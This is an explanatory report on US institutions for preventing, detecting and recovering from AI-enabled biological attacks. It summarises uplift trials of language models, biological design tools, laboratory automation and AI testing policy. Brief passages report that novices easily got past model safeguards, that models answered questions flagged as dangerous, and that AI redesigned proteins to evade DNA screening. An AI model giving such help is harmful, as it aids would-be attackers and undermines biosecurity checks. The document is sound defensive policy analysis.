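# National institutions for preventing, detecting and recovering from AI-enabled biological attacks

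## What must a national strategy for biological threats cover?

A biological threat is harm from a disease-causing organism or toxin, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Biodefense is everything a state does to prevent, detect, respond to and recover from such harm. It involves many parts of government, because a single outbreak can require doctors, vets, detectives, intelligence analysts and crews who decontaminate buildings. In the United States, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024) counts 15 federal departments, nine independent agencies and one independent institution with some responsibility for biodefense. A government uses a national biodefense strategy to set goals for all the bodies involved and divide the tasks among them.

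Artificial intelligence is relevant to biological threats mainly when the release is deliberate. An AI-enabled attack is a deliberate release in which AI helped with knowledge, planning, laboratory work or the design of the agent. Mostly the same institutions would handle such an attack as handle influenza and laboratory leaks, so they are described first.

### Three origins

Most new human diseases come from animals. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) recounts in a survey of past cases that SARS, MERS, Ebola and HIV all did. Accidents have also caused outbreaks. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people, and in 2004 two researchers' exposure to viruses at a Beijing institute set off a SARS outbreak. Deliberate attacks are rarer, but anthrax letters killed five people and infected seventeen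 others in the United States in 2001, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried repeatedly to use anthrax and botulinum toxin.

These cases seem distinct only in hindsight. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues use COVID-19, with at least 7 million reported deaths, as their leading example of a natural threat, but they also note that the debate over a laboratory origin persists.

In the first days of an outbreak, there is usually little evidence of its origin. People fall ill days after exposure, so there is no scene to seal off, and anyone responsible has had time to leave. The first patients tend to have a fever or a cough, and their doctors reasonably test for common infections. Identifying the organism may not reveal the origin either, because the White House's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2018) notes that dangerous pathogens exist "in the environment, animal reservoirs, humans, and laboratories".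 Governments can also lie about the cause. Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat, and outside scientists did not publish their reconstruction of the leak until 1994.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wrote a fictional attack scenario in which people and animals are sick for more than a month before anyone realises what has happened. Nine weeks after the attack, Congress still does not know who did it. Each of these delays has happened in some real outbreak, though the scenario itself is not evidence.

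So the clinic, the laboratory and the health department have to start work without knowing the origin. This is the practical reason for an all-hazards approach, which uses the same institutions and capabilities to prepare for natural, accidental and deliberate events. Both US strategies adopt this approach. The origin matters more as the event goes on, because an attacker may strike again, a leaking laboratory has to close, and a virus from livestock may keep spreading to people.

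### The AI and biology terms

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text that answers questions in ordinary language. It can summarise biology research, explain a technique and help a user work out why an experiment failed. This helps students, but it could also help an attacker. Researchers measure this risk as uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it, so a model that only repeats a textbook gives little uplift to someone who already has the book.

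Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as DNA sequences and protein structures, to predict or design proteins, genes or genomes. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules they bind. Evo 2, trained on 9 trillion nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA and RNA), can both predict and design. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues put broad models like Evo 2 in a separate class, "biological foundation models", but "design tool" in its wider sense covers both. Evo 2 is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters, and its developers cannot monitor or withdraw downloaded copies.

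Laboratories routinely buy made-to-order DNA from companies, which build the molecule from a sequence the laboratory sends and ship it. The price has fallen from about $4 per base pair in the early 2000s to about 10 cents. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone until someone turns it into physical material, so governments care about synthesis screening, the checking of orders and customers before the material is shipped.

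### What each function produces

In section 104 of title 6 of the U.S. Code, *National biodefense strategy*, Congress lists prevention, deterrence, preparedness, detection, response, attribution, recovery and mitigation as parts of biodefense. Six functions are enough to work out who depends on whom. Response needs to be split in two, because quarantining people and making vaccines are different jobs under different laws. Every function needs preparedness, and deterrence largely results from doing the others well.

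Prevention consists of keeping dangerous organisms and the means of making them away from people who would misuse them, and stopping leaks from legitimate laboratories. If it works, fewer people can mount an attack. It also leaves records that investigators can later use to trace who held which pathogen and who ordered which DNA.

Detection means noticing an unusual illness or organism and confirming what it is. It produces an alert, along with a sample and preferably a genome sequence. Containment cannot begin until there is an alert, and vaccine designers need the sequence to start work. One method, metagenomic sequencing, reads all the genetic material in a sample, so a laboratory can find an unknown pathogen without a specific test for it.

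Attribution establishes whether the event was natural, accidental or deliberate, and who was responsible. Prosecutors, diplomats and military planners rely on the finding, which may be more or less certain. Prevention also depends on attribution, since police cannot stop a second release by a person they have not identified.

Containment slows the spread of disease by isolating the sick, quarantining the exposed, restricting travel or culling animals. This gives developers time to produce medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs, diagnostic tests and protective equipment). The countermeasures function succeeds only when these products reach the people who need them. Recovery, which means decontaminating places and restoring services and supplies, also depends on these products, because cleaning crews need respirators and staff need protection before they return to work. It restores the hospitals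 and laboratories that will have to detect the next event.

The deadlines in the White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022) show how much depends on the early steps of a response. The plan sets targets of 30 days for a test specific to the new pathogen, 130 days for enough vaccine for the whole US population, and seven days for a recovery strategy. All three periods start at the "determination" that a significant incident may be under way. The plan also allows a week for an initial assessment of the threat, starting earlier, when a laboratory has a suitable sample. For the time before that, the goal is to detect pathogens "soon after they emerge", with no number of days given. A government could therefore meet all these deadlines even if it had lost a month before they began.

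### Plans, leads, powers and money

Strategies, lead agencies, legal authorities and appropriations are easily confused. A strategy sets goals and assigns tasks, but it doesn't create powers or funds. The White House wrote its 2022 plan to be carried out under existing statutes and "subject to the availability of appropriations". A lead agency directs a function and answers for it, while other bodies support it. A legal authority is a statute, or a regulation made under one, that allows an agency to act and sometimes to compel others. An appropriation is an act of Congress that lets an agency spend a given sum for a given purpose.

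The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that handles emergency medical countermeasures, publishes a five-year budget for them. The opening letter of ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) describes the figures as "indicative of the assessed need" and no substitute for the president's budget request. Neither the estimate nor the request itself provides funding.

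Suppose the first traces of a new virus are in a city's sewage.

- With no strategy, nobody has decided that sewage is worth watching, or each agency watches it with a system that cannot exchange data with the others.
- With no lead agency, several offices hold part of the picture and none has the duty to put it together. The 2022 plan comes close to this. It gives the early-warning plan to two White House offices, analysis and forecasting to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the rules for sharing data to four departments. One recommendation that The Republic of Agora (2026), a website, published in February would make CDC the lead for this kind of integration.
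- With no legal authority, the utility or the laboratory can decline to hand over its results.
- With no appropriation, the sample stays in a freezer.

The outcome is the same each time, which is that no one raises the alarm.

### The strategies of 2018 and 2022

Section 104 requires the secretaries of defense, health, homeland security and agriculture to write a national strategy together and review it every two years. The White House issued the first in 2018, with a memorandum that made the strategy and its implementation plan the authoritative source of goals and definitions for federal biodefense. The second came out in October 2022 and was still the latest in September 2026, when the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* called for a revision.

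The two have the same skeleton, five goals with 23 objectives beneath them:

1. Understand the risks well enough to make decisions, including through surveillance. The 2022 version adds "detection" to the title of this goal.
2. Prevent incidents, by limiting natural spread, making laboratories safer and denying weapons to states and terrorists.
3. Prepare, so that incidents do less damage. Countermeasures, public health capacity and stockpiles of protective equipment are here.
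4. Respond rapidly.
5. Recover, restoring "the community, the economy, and the environment".

The main change between 2018 and 2022 was the level of commitment. The 2018 tasks for risk awareness and prevention have no deadlines or named agencies, and many use vague verbs such as "improve" and "promote". The 2022 plan, written after COVID-19, has the timed targets described above and a lead for almost every action, though some of those leads are only nominal. Screening of DNA orders has five leads (the departments of agriculture, commerce and health, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the White House science office), with seven more bodies in support. Planning for decontamination after an incident, by contrast, has only the EPA as lead.

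The goals also fit the six functions unevenly. Attribution has no goal of its own and is split among risk awareness, prevention and response. Recovery has its own goal with four objectives, but the 2022 plan lists only two actions for it, one of which is to update or develop "additional policy, guidance and practices". Preparedness, by contrast, takes up seven pages. The 2022 account of threats mentions biotechnology and synthetic biology but not AI. The White House published it a month before ChatGPT was released.

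### Who does what in the United States

These are the 2022 assignments in outline, with later changes worked in. Statutes are sections of the US Code unless marked otherwise.

| Function | Main US bodies | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | FBI for criminal plots; CDC and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) for select agents; five co-leads for DNA orders; CAISI for testing AI models | 18 USC 175–178 (biological weapons crimes); 42 USC 262a and 7 USC 8401 (select agents) |
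| Detection | CDC for people; USDA for animals and crops; DHS for combining data across agencies | 42 USC 247d-4 (public health surveillance); 6 USC 195b (biosurveillance integration) |
| Attribution | FBI and HHS, with the intelligence agencies | 18 USC 175–178 and 2332a (weapons of mass destruction); 28 CFR 0.85 (FBI's role) |
| Containment | State and local health authorities; CDC at the border and between states; USDA for animals and plants | State law; 42 USC 264–271 (quarantine); 7 USC 7701 and 8301 onward (plant and animal health) |
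| Countermeasures | ASPR, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Food and Drug Administration, all within HHS; Department of War | 42 USC 247d-6b (stockpile and procurement); 42 USC 247d-7e (advanced development) |
| Recovery | EPA for decontamination; DHS after a disaster declaration, otherwise HHS or USDA | 42 USC 5121 onward (Stafford Act, on disaster relief) |

Select agents are the pathogens and toxins on the government's control list, which only registered laboratories may hold. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced AI models. Prevention is less well covered than its row in the table suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, the country has no overarching biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond the select agent programme.

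Several of these entries have changed recently, and the statutes don't always reflect which offices still exist. Section 591 of title 6 provides for a DHS office for countering weapons of mass destruction, led by an assistant secretary. *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026), a post on the trade blog Chemical Facility Security News, reports that the office has closed and that, after the 2026 DHS spending law, the department spread its staff, money and functions among other units. A civil servant coordinates them, but there is no longer an assistant secretary responsible for them.

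The 2022 plan gave much of the surveillance work abroad to the US Agency for International Development, which the administration folded into the State Department in 2025. OPPR, the White House pandemic office that Congress created, has lost its separate role because the administration moved pandemic preparedness into the National Security Council. ASPR was still operating inside HHS in July 2026, but one department can now fund countermeasures while another awards the contracts. Under its *Interagency Agreement* with the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), NIH transfers funds to that department, which awards contracts to develop drugs, tests and protective equipment.

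## How does AI change the attacks a country must prepare for?

A biological attack requires knowledge, a suitable organism and enough practical skill to work with it. AI could make all three easier to acquire. Language models can explain and troubleshoot for people with little training, design tools may help experts produce agents that do not exist in nature, and automation reduces manual work. The evidence is best for language models, because researchers have tested how people perform with them in controlled trials.

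### Help for people with less skill

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that people with modest scientific backgrounds write "significantly stronger" plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they have a leading AI model. The Commission cites no study for this, but its description fits a series of trials by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Participants had up to two days to draft an acquisition plan, some with only the internet and others with a version of Claude that had no safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had 8 to 10 people and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

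*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the uplift in these trials helped push Anthropic towards stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, but it also calls samples of this size extremely small. Groups of ten can reveal a large effect but cannot measure it well. A high grade for a written plan also does not prove that anyone could carry it out.

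Zhang and colleagues ran a larger study, with 57 novices and eight sets of hard biology problems, all done on a computer. It again compared novices who had language models with novices who had the internet alone. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with language models, or about three and a half times as high. The study's main reported figure, 4.16, is an odds ratio. On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, the novices with AI also beat the experts, though the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. One long virology task showed no benefit from AI. Everyone doing it had already received the key scientific paper, so a good part of the benefit on other tasks may have come from finding the right information.

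A study of laboratory work found a much weaker effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 people with almost no laboratory experience for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a type of virus that does not cause disease. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the leading language models of the time, with their safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

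This result does not rule out an effect, because with so few finishers the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

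That trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and its models are now more than a year old. Newer trials have used stronger models and better-trained people, but they tested only written plans, not laboratory work. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult virus. Graders looked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, and ten using the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The six with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos group. Every protocol contained at least one of the errors. An earlier group using the still older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, so progress between models is less regular than the Commission implies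 when it writes of a gap that closed "in mere months".

A defensive exercise gives the clearest sign that AI can stand in for specialist knowledge. Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and asked each pair to design protection for a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were general microbiologists, and two of their pairs outscored every pair that had a plant-disease specialist. The pairs did in 16 hours what the graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with a newer model and five pairs, the pairs with specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of pair. No pair worked without AI in either round, so the time saved is only the graders' estimate.

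Tested alone, AI models answer questions much better than human experts. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical laboratory problems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that virologists answering within their own fields scored 22.1%, while the best model in the original study scored 43.8%. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1, only slightly higher than its April model's score.

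Novices gain much knowledge from AI models but little laboratory success, partly because they cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. In Anthropic's September tests, reviewers found order-of-magnitude errors and guessed figures, and the users who caught such mistakes were mostly those who knew how to challenge the model. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners. If so, a biology graduate with a good model is a greater concern than a layman with one.

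The other usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn at the bench and rarely write down. This barrier may be lower than biologists assume. Growing cells was thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the novices in Hong and colleagues' study who had only the internet managed it. Chan and colleagues also describe a later analysis that argues the barrier is overstated and found that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus, though this does not show that a novice would succeed by following the guidance.

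Results also depend on what the AI is compared with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, another AI developer, describes a small planning trial in which novices used either Reflection's Beam model or a rival model, Kimi K3. Such a comparison helps in deciding whether releasing one more model would add to the risk. It cannot show how much AI now helps novices in total, and that total could keep rising even if each new model passed the comparison. Reflection did no laboratory validation and states that the study's results are not statistically significant.

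### New agents from design tools

A skilled team can already work with known pathogens. AI's attraction for such a team is that design tools might let it make something new.

The furthest published step in that direction is the design of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. Researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to generate complete genomes based on that of a small, well-known phage, and *Science* published the work in August 2026. Chan and colleagues report that laboratory tests produced 16 viable phages with substantial sequence novelty. These were whole viruses that could reproduce, whereas earlier tools had designed working proteins.

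No published study has used AI to design a new human pathogen and shown that it works. The review by Chan and colleagues describes a series of steps that runs from predicting a protein's structure, through designing a protein, a gene and a genome, to making a viable organism and finally a hazardous one. The AI-designed phages reach the second-to-last step. To do serious harm, a new virus would also have to replicate well in people, spread between them and make them ill, and a novel sequence doesn't guarantee any of this. The phages had an existing virus as their template, and later work cited in the review found that Evo 2's viable genomes closely resemble known ones.

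Design tools have so far needed a specialist to run them, but language models are starting to do this work. In one of Anthropic's September tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 used measurements of unfamiliar RNA sequences to predict how other sequences would perform and to design better ones. Compared with 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, it scored above the 90th percentile for prediction and above the 75th for design. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, calculates that the humans had between two and ten times the model's resources, so these results may understate its relative ability.

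*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tests language models on the use of protein design tools and suggests that the models reduce the expertise needed for significant portions of a viral protein design workflow. The benchmark did not compare people working with and without AI, so how much the models would help people is unknown. The models also had scaffolding, software that guides them through the steps.

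AI-enabled biological tools are easy to find. One survey in Chan and colleagues' review counted 1,107 of them in 76 countries. Among the leading tools it examined closely, 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

### Automation of laboratory work

The novices in Hong and colleagues' study failed mostly at hands-on laboratory work, so a machine that does this work could change the result. Hong and colleagues say their findings may not hold once language models are connected to automated laboratories.

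Chan and colleagues describe several connections between AI and laboratory robots. In three experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs that directed a liquid-handling robot, which assembled DNA with the expected sequence. BioMARS, which combines AI with a two-armed robot, grew cells about as well as people working by hand. In the laboratory robotics study *LabApprentice* (November 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for the robot and the instruments, while the researchers designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged the results against every criterion.

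That division of labour is typical of the evidence. These are demonstrations by specialists who own the equipment and know what a good result looks like, and no trial of automation is comparable to Hong and colleagues' trial of language models. For now, the effect of automation is plausible but unmeasured. It would matter more for an organisation that owns a robot, or for a customer of a company that rents out automated laboratories, than for a lone attacker, who has no robot.

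### The case for scepticism

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (March 2025) that existing AI tools could design toxins and other fairly simple molecules, but not a new virus from scratch. The data to train a tool that could design a virus did not exist, and any AI-generated design still had to be physically built and tested.

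The AI-designed phage genomes have made part of the Academies' judgement out of date. AI can now design a complete, working viral genome if it starts from a known one. The judgement is still consistent with all published work on viruses that infect people. But the lack of published counterexamples is weak evidence, because responsible researchers would be unlikely to attempt such a design, let alone publish it. The point about physical work has held up best. Hong and colleagues' trial directly supports it, though automation could make it less true.

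Arnold and Mauroni (2026), specialists in chemical and biological defence, raise a different objection in *Possible Is Not Plausible*. They argue that imagined catastrophes have pushed analysis of real weapons out of planning. While AI scenarios dominate the headlines, they write, Russia is using the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine and the Chinese military is rethinking biological warfare. They trace this pattern to the years after September 2001, when they say speculative scenarios from people in adjacent fields drowned out the experts.

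Arnold and Mauroni's argument about money is the hardest to answer. The Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has been roughly flat for 20 years. If planners keep adding hypothetical weapons to the list, the same budget must cover more threats, and the defences soldiers carry get worse. The government has also been cutting the offices and advisory bodies that could tell a serious threat from a fanciful one, and it stopped funding a University of Maryland database of non-state actors' attempts to use chemical and biological weapons. Arnold and Mauroni accept that the worries about AI may be valid, but they want a threat assessment that goes beyond proof of concept before those worries take priority over existing threats.

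Trials with novices and biologists now provide some of the evidence Arnold and Mauroni ask for, because they measure AI's effect instead of relying on scenarios. Several show real uplift, but the trials also support Arnold and Mauroni's scorn for the idea that anyone with a chatbot can cause mass casualties. No trial can show who wants to cause such harm, or whether they would choose biology over a bomb, so the critique still holds on intent. Their point about budgets also holds. It applies most strongly to buying defences for particular imagined agents, and less to faster detection or better respirators, which would also be useful in an ordinary epidemic.

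### Does the attacker have the advantage?

If attacks do become easier, a good deal depends on whether defence can keep up. Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, argued in August 2025 that biology favours the attacker. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), a blog post on their paper, goes through the five differences on which the argument rests:

- Pathogens multiply and spread by themselves, while vaccines must go through discovery, testing, approval, manufacture and distribution.
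- Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Vaccines, stockpiles and response systems cost billions, and the cost never ends.
- An attacker picks one pathogen out of more than 1,500 known to infect humans, and chooses the time and place. The defender has to be ready for all of them.
- An attacker can fail and try again, while a single failure of defence could be catastrophic.
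- Defenders have more money, better equipment and open access to science. This is the only difference in their favour.

The list is persuasive about pandemics but less so about other attacks. Most releases, like the anthrax letters of 2001, would not start a pandemic. Failure also carries risks for the attacker, because each attempt could lead to an accident, an informer or an arrest. The number of possible pathogens matters less when one defence works against many of them, as clean indoor air does, and the blog post includes such defences among its remedies.

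The RAND paper is not mainly about AI, but AI most affects the defenders' one advantage, because it spreads expertise that used to require an institution. Defenders get the same technology. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) expect AI to improve detection and crisis response as well as weapons, and conclude that it complicates the balance between attackers and defenders. Nobody has yet shown which side gains more.

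In August 2026, RAND published nine strategies against AI-enabled attacks. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) groups them under four aims: controlling access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, detecting misuse early, and deterring people from trying. Steph Guerra, lead author of the RAND report, told Owens that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Guerra proposes tiered access to biological data, so that legitimate scientists can still use the most sensitive datasets. The RAND report also treats public health preparedness as deterrence, because an attack that would achieve little is less tempting.

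The strategies are meant for actors ranging from lone individuals to groups with state backing, and the four aims would not work equally well on all of them. Chan and colleagues' account of what each type gains from AI suggests where each aim would count:

| Actor | What AI adds | Which aims would probably matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | Information and troubleshooting; practical skill remains a limit | Controlling information and materials |
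| Organised group | Information that members can turn into action by pooling skills and equipment | Disrupting access to materials; early detection, since a group leaves more traces |
| Insider in a laboratory | Help for someone who already has access and can bypass checks | Detecting misuse inside the institution |
| State | A small relative gain on top of specialists, private data and advanced facilities | Deterrence, including preparedness |

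Restrictions on AI models and DNA orders are most effective against the least capable attackers, because a state can train its own models and make its own DNA.

### What this demands of institutions

AI could allow more people to attempt an attack. There is good evidence that it helps novices with planning, but little that it helps them with the later steps. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices answered questions that used to need an expert, but in Hong and colleagues' study, novices mostly could not finish the laboratory work. Police and intelligence agencies therefore cannot watch only the few people with advanced training in virology. The most likely new suspects have some scientific education but no record of work with dangerous organisms, so agencies would not find them through the register of laboratories that hold select agents.

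An attacker might use an agent that is not on any list. Select agent rules name particular organisms, and companies that make DNA have mostly compared orders with known dangerous sequences. The Commission cites a 2025 study in which AI tools redesigned dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening programs missed them. The evidence that AI can design whole organisms is limited to the phages. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that fixed lists will fail once new organisms are easy to design, but it also says that AI at the time was far from making this possible. Governments have some time to adopt rules based on what a sequence does and to expand the use of metagenomic sequencing.

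AI may give investigators less time to notice preparations for an attack. The graders in Anthropic's crop exercise thought that AI had cut months of planning to two working days, and in Hong and colleagues' trial the AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Planning is only one stage of an attack, and the later stages have not sped up to the same degree. None of the trials provides evidence that an outbreak would spread faster because AI had helped to cause it. Shortening the 130-day vaccine target in the 2022 US plan would not make up for time investigators lose before a release.

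AI could make the origin of an outbreak harder to establish. The Commission wants the government to pay for tools to distinguish natural sequences from AI-generated ones, and for ways to mark what design tools produce. The phage results give some reason for concern, because a designed genome that stays close to its natural relatives might pass for one of them. No study described here has tested whether investigators would mistake such a genome for a natural one. To attribute an attack, they would in any case have to rely more on evidence outside the genome, such as purchases, messages and laboratory records.

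Much of that evidence belongs to private companies. An AI developer can see a user's questions, a DNA supplier can see the orders, and the owner of an automated laboratory can see the experiments, but none of them sees the whole plan. Safeguards do not reliably stop people from asking an AI for help. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. Records of use may therefore be the best warning available. The Commission wants companies and government to share threat information with each other, as they do in cybersecurity. With an open-weight model there may be no record, so the first warning would have to come from an order for materials or from a patient.

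## Who should test and restrict AI models that could help an attacker?

In the United States, the company that builds an AI model decides whether it is too dangerous to release. Federal agencies can test the model before release if the company agrees, but no federal statute specifically authorizes officials to block a release because of the model's biological capabilities.

Keeping a model from helping an attacker requires defining which capabilities are dangerous, testing for them before release, deciding on safeguards, watching for misuse, reporting serious incidents and acting on the reports. As of late 2026, developers do most of this, usually without being legally required to.

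| Task | Who does it now | Basis | If a developer declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define a dangerous capability | Each developer; the National Security Agency (NSA) for hacking only | Company policy; executive order for the NSA | Its models have no biological threshold |
| Test before release | The developer and evaluators it hires; CAISI and partner agencies by agreement | Voluntary | The model comes out without a government test |
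| Decide on safeguards | The developer | Voluntary | Users get the model without them |
| Watch for misuse | The developer, for models it runs itself | Voluntary | Probably nobody watches |
| Report incidents | The developer | Voluntary at federal level; state law in California | Federal agencies may never hear of it; California can impose fines |
| Act on reports | The developer, by banning users; the FBI and intelligence agencies | Terms of service; criminal and intelligence law | Agencies have only what they find themselves |

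California is an exception to the voluntary pattern. Its 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. The law mainly defines these incidents as harm that has already occurred or models that escape control, so a company would probably not have to report a suspicious user it stopped in time.

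### CAISI and its partners

CAISI is the closest the federal government has to a general tester of AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST set it up as the AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became CAISSI, because the president had told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Most proposals for its future still call it CAISI.

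NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main contact in government. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, with biosecurity as one of three named priorities. It cannot require developers to submit a model or stop a release. It also has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which conflicts slightly with its role as an impartial evaluator.

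Five companies have agreed to have their models tested. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the new agreements also provide for assessments after release.

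A standards agency has few weapons experts, so CAISI depends on other departments for that expertise. The TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the institute formed in November 2024, brings in specialists from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. CAISI also works with the intelligence agencies on test methods. A realistic biological test may need classified weapons information, but CAISI leads only the unclassified work.

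CAISI's recent public assessments have mostly been about hacking. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a Chinese model that CAISI examined with its British counterpart, and in September CAISI assessed the hacking abilities of another Chinese model, GLM-5.3. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which could give developers a common method.

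The first benchmark from CAISI's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, covers chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject. The test, DualChem, has 600 questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Roughly 30 leading models averaged about 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous, and the balance of risk and benefit made no visible difference. Scale's policy chief argues that governments need private tests like this because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. The argument is sound and applies equally to biology, although Scale has a commercial interest in selling such tests.

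CAISI would need money for that. Nabi (2026) reports in *Biodefense Blind Spot* a proposed 35% cut to CAISI's budget for fiscal year 2026 and supports a call for at least $8–10 million a year for NIST's AI safety work. By comparison, the health agencies' pandemic preparedness budget was about $20 billion in fiscal year 2024.

### US policy since 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to a general legal duty by requiring companies to tell the Commerce Department about their largest models, including the results of safety tests. The order covered most models only if their training used more than 10^26 computing operations, but it lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so it treated biological design tools as a separate risk. It did not require companies to seek approval before release, and President Trump revoked it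 in January 2025.

According to Nabi, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs NIST to evaluate frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones) for dangerous biological capabilities, but provides no funding, testing protocols or means of enforcement.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a much more detailed scheme, but it covers hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, decide how capable a model must be at cyber operations to count as a "covered frontier model". Classified tests inform the decision. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory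 licensing or preclearance.

The order does not mention biology. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security run the scheme, and the health department has no named role. The order prioritises prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and the statutes it lists cover identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. A model that was very good at virology but mediocre at hacking would not be "covered", and a protein design tool would almost never qualify.

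The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a test of hacking ability. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), so outsiders could not check whether it covered biology at all. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues for strengthening the order with verifiable evidence, so that nobody has to rely entirely on "institutional faith".

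Trump signed two more documents on 29 September 2026. One was an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which makes "super intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

The other was a two-page accord with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA, and it does cover biology. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities, with biosecurity among the named risks. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor checks again, and a committee of independent directors receives reports from all three. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

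The weakness for biodefense is that none of the four layers includes a government body. A board could therefore learn from those reports that its model gives serious help with a weapon, and have no duty under the accord to tell anyone outside the company.

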